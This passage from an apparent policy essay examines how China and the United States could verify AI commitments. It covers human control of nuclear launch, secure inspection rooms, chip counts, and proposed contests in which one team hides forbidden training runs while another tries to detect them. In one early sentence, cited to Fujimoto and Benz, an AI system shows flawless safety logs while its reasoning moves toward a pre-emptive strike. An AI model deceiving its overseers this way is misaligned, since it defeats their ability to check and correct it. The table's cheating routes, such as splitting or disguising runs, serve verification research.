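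**Human control** is even harder to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve a launch in an exercise and learn little about what would happen in a crisis. Records might not help either. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI system that displays perfect logs of every safety check while its reasoning leads towards a pre-emptive strike.

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Procedure required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. His presence mattered only because he was willing to distrust the system, and no inspector could measure that willingness. Whistleblowers are less likely to help in nuclear command than in a commercial laboratory, because fewer people are involved and governments vet them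 thoroughly. The best reply is that leaders have little reason to break a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so the promise may be worth making even if nobody can check it.

**Secrecy** is the objection Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict, since an inspection that catches cheating may also reveal something a rival can exploit. AI makes this problem worse in one way, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas seeing a missile does not give an inspector the missile.

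Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computer room. The inspecting side supplies and controls the computers, while the inspected side controls the doors and cables, so a lot of data can go in but only a short answer can come out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Confidential Computing, a security feature of some existing chips, works on a similar principle. The UK AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic in a trial of confidential safety tests. But the two were not adversaries, so their trial did little to show whether the method would survive an attack by Chinese or American intelligence.

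Governments could also make some secrets easier to protect by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Inspectors could then count chips at commercial sites without going near missiles. But if the armed forces built their own large data centres, the two governments would have to let each other's inspectors into them or leave them out of the agreement.

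### Which promises are easiest to check

Some of the commitments that governments might make are far more checkable than others.

| Commitment, from easiest to hardest to check | Evidence of a breach | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing the weights of certain models | The published files | Pass the weights on privately, or blame a thief |
| Keeping chip totals below a limit | Factory records, serial numbers and site visits | Use smuggled chips or old ones missing from the register |
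| Not carrying out very large training runs | Chip counts, plus evidence of what the chips did | Divide the run or disguise it as other work |
| Limiting AI in weapons | Exercises, exports and captured equipment | Change the software after an inspection |
| Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch | Procedures and testimony | Let officers approve whatever the system recommends |

A rule against publishing model weights would be the easiest to verify, because a company cannot publish a model secretly. But detection would come too late to undo the harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that when somebody runs an open-weight model on a personal computer, no shared system exists for monitoring it. The rule would therefore have to deter companies before they publish.

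Chip totals are easier to verify than training runs because inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can check what the chips are being used for. The order could change depending on the limits chosen. For example, a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations might be easier to check than a chip total that had to be accurate to within a few hundred chips.

Weapons rank low in the table because the same drone can carry different software from one day to the next. Captured equipment might show that a weapon could choose its own targets, but only after the fighting had started. The clearest public commitment China and the United States have made on AI so far concerns human control of nuclear weapons, which is at the bottom of the table.

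### A test that could settle the technical question

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then asking the best available experts to defeat the methods, and only then mass-producing the equipment. The most informative test would be a contest at a real data centre. One team would try to train a forbidden model while pretending to do permitted work, and the other would try to detect the training with only the access a treaty would allow. American and Chinese experts could take turns on each side.

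They would need to repeat the contest many times. If the inspectors caught 20 attempts out of 20, they could still be missing as many as 14 per cent of all attempts, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. With 60 out of 60, the figure falls to 5 per cent. They would also need to include honest runs to test for false alarms, because constant false alarms would damage relations between the two governments. To test secrecy, the hosts could place invented secrets in the data centre and check whether the inspectors learned any of them.

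Success would show that governments could verify what happens at declared sites. Iraq showed that this isn't enough, because a country can also hide undeclared sites. A separate team should hide groups of 290, 2,900 and 7,000 working chips somewhere in a large country, and searchers should try to find them using satellites, electricity records and sales documents. If they found the group of 7,000 but not the group of 290, a limit near 10²⁵ operations might be enforceable against hidden sites, while MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would depend almost entirely on the chip register.
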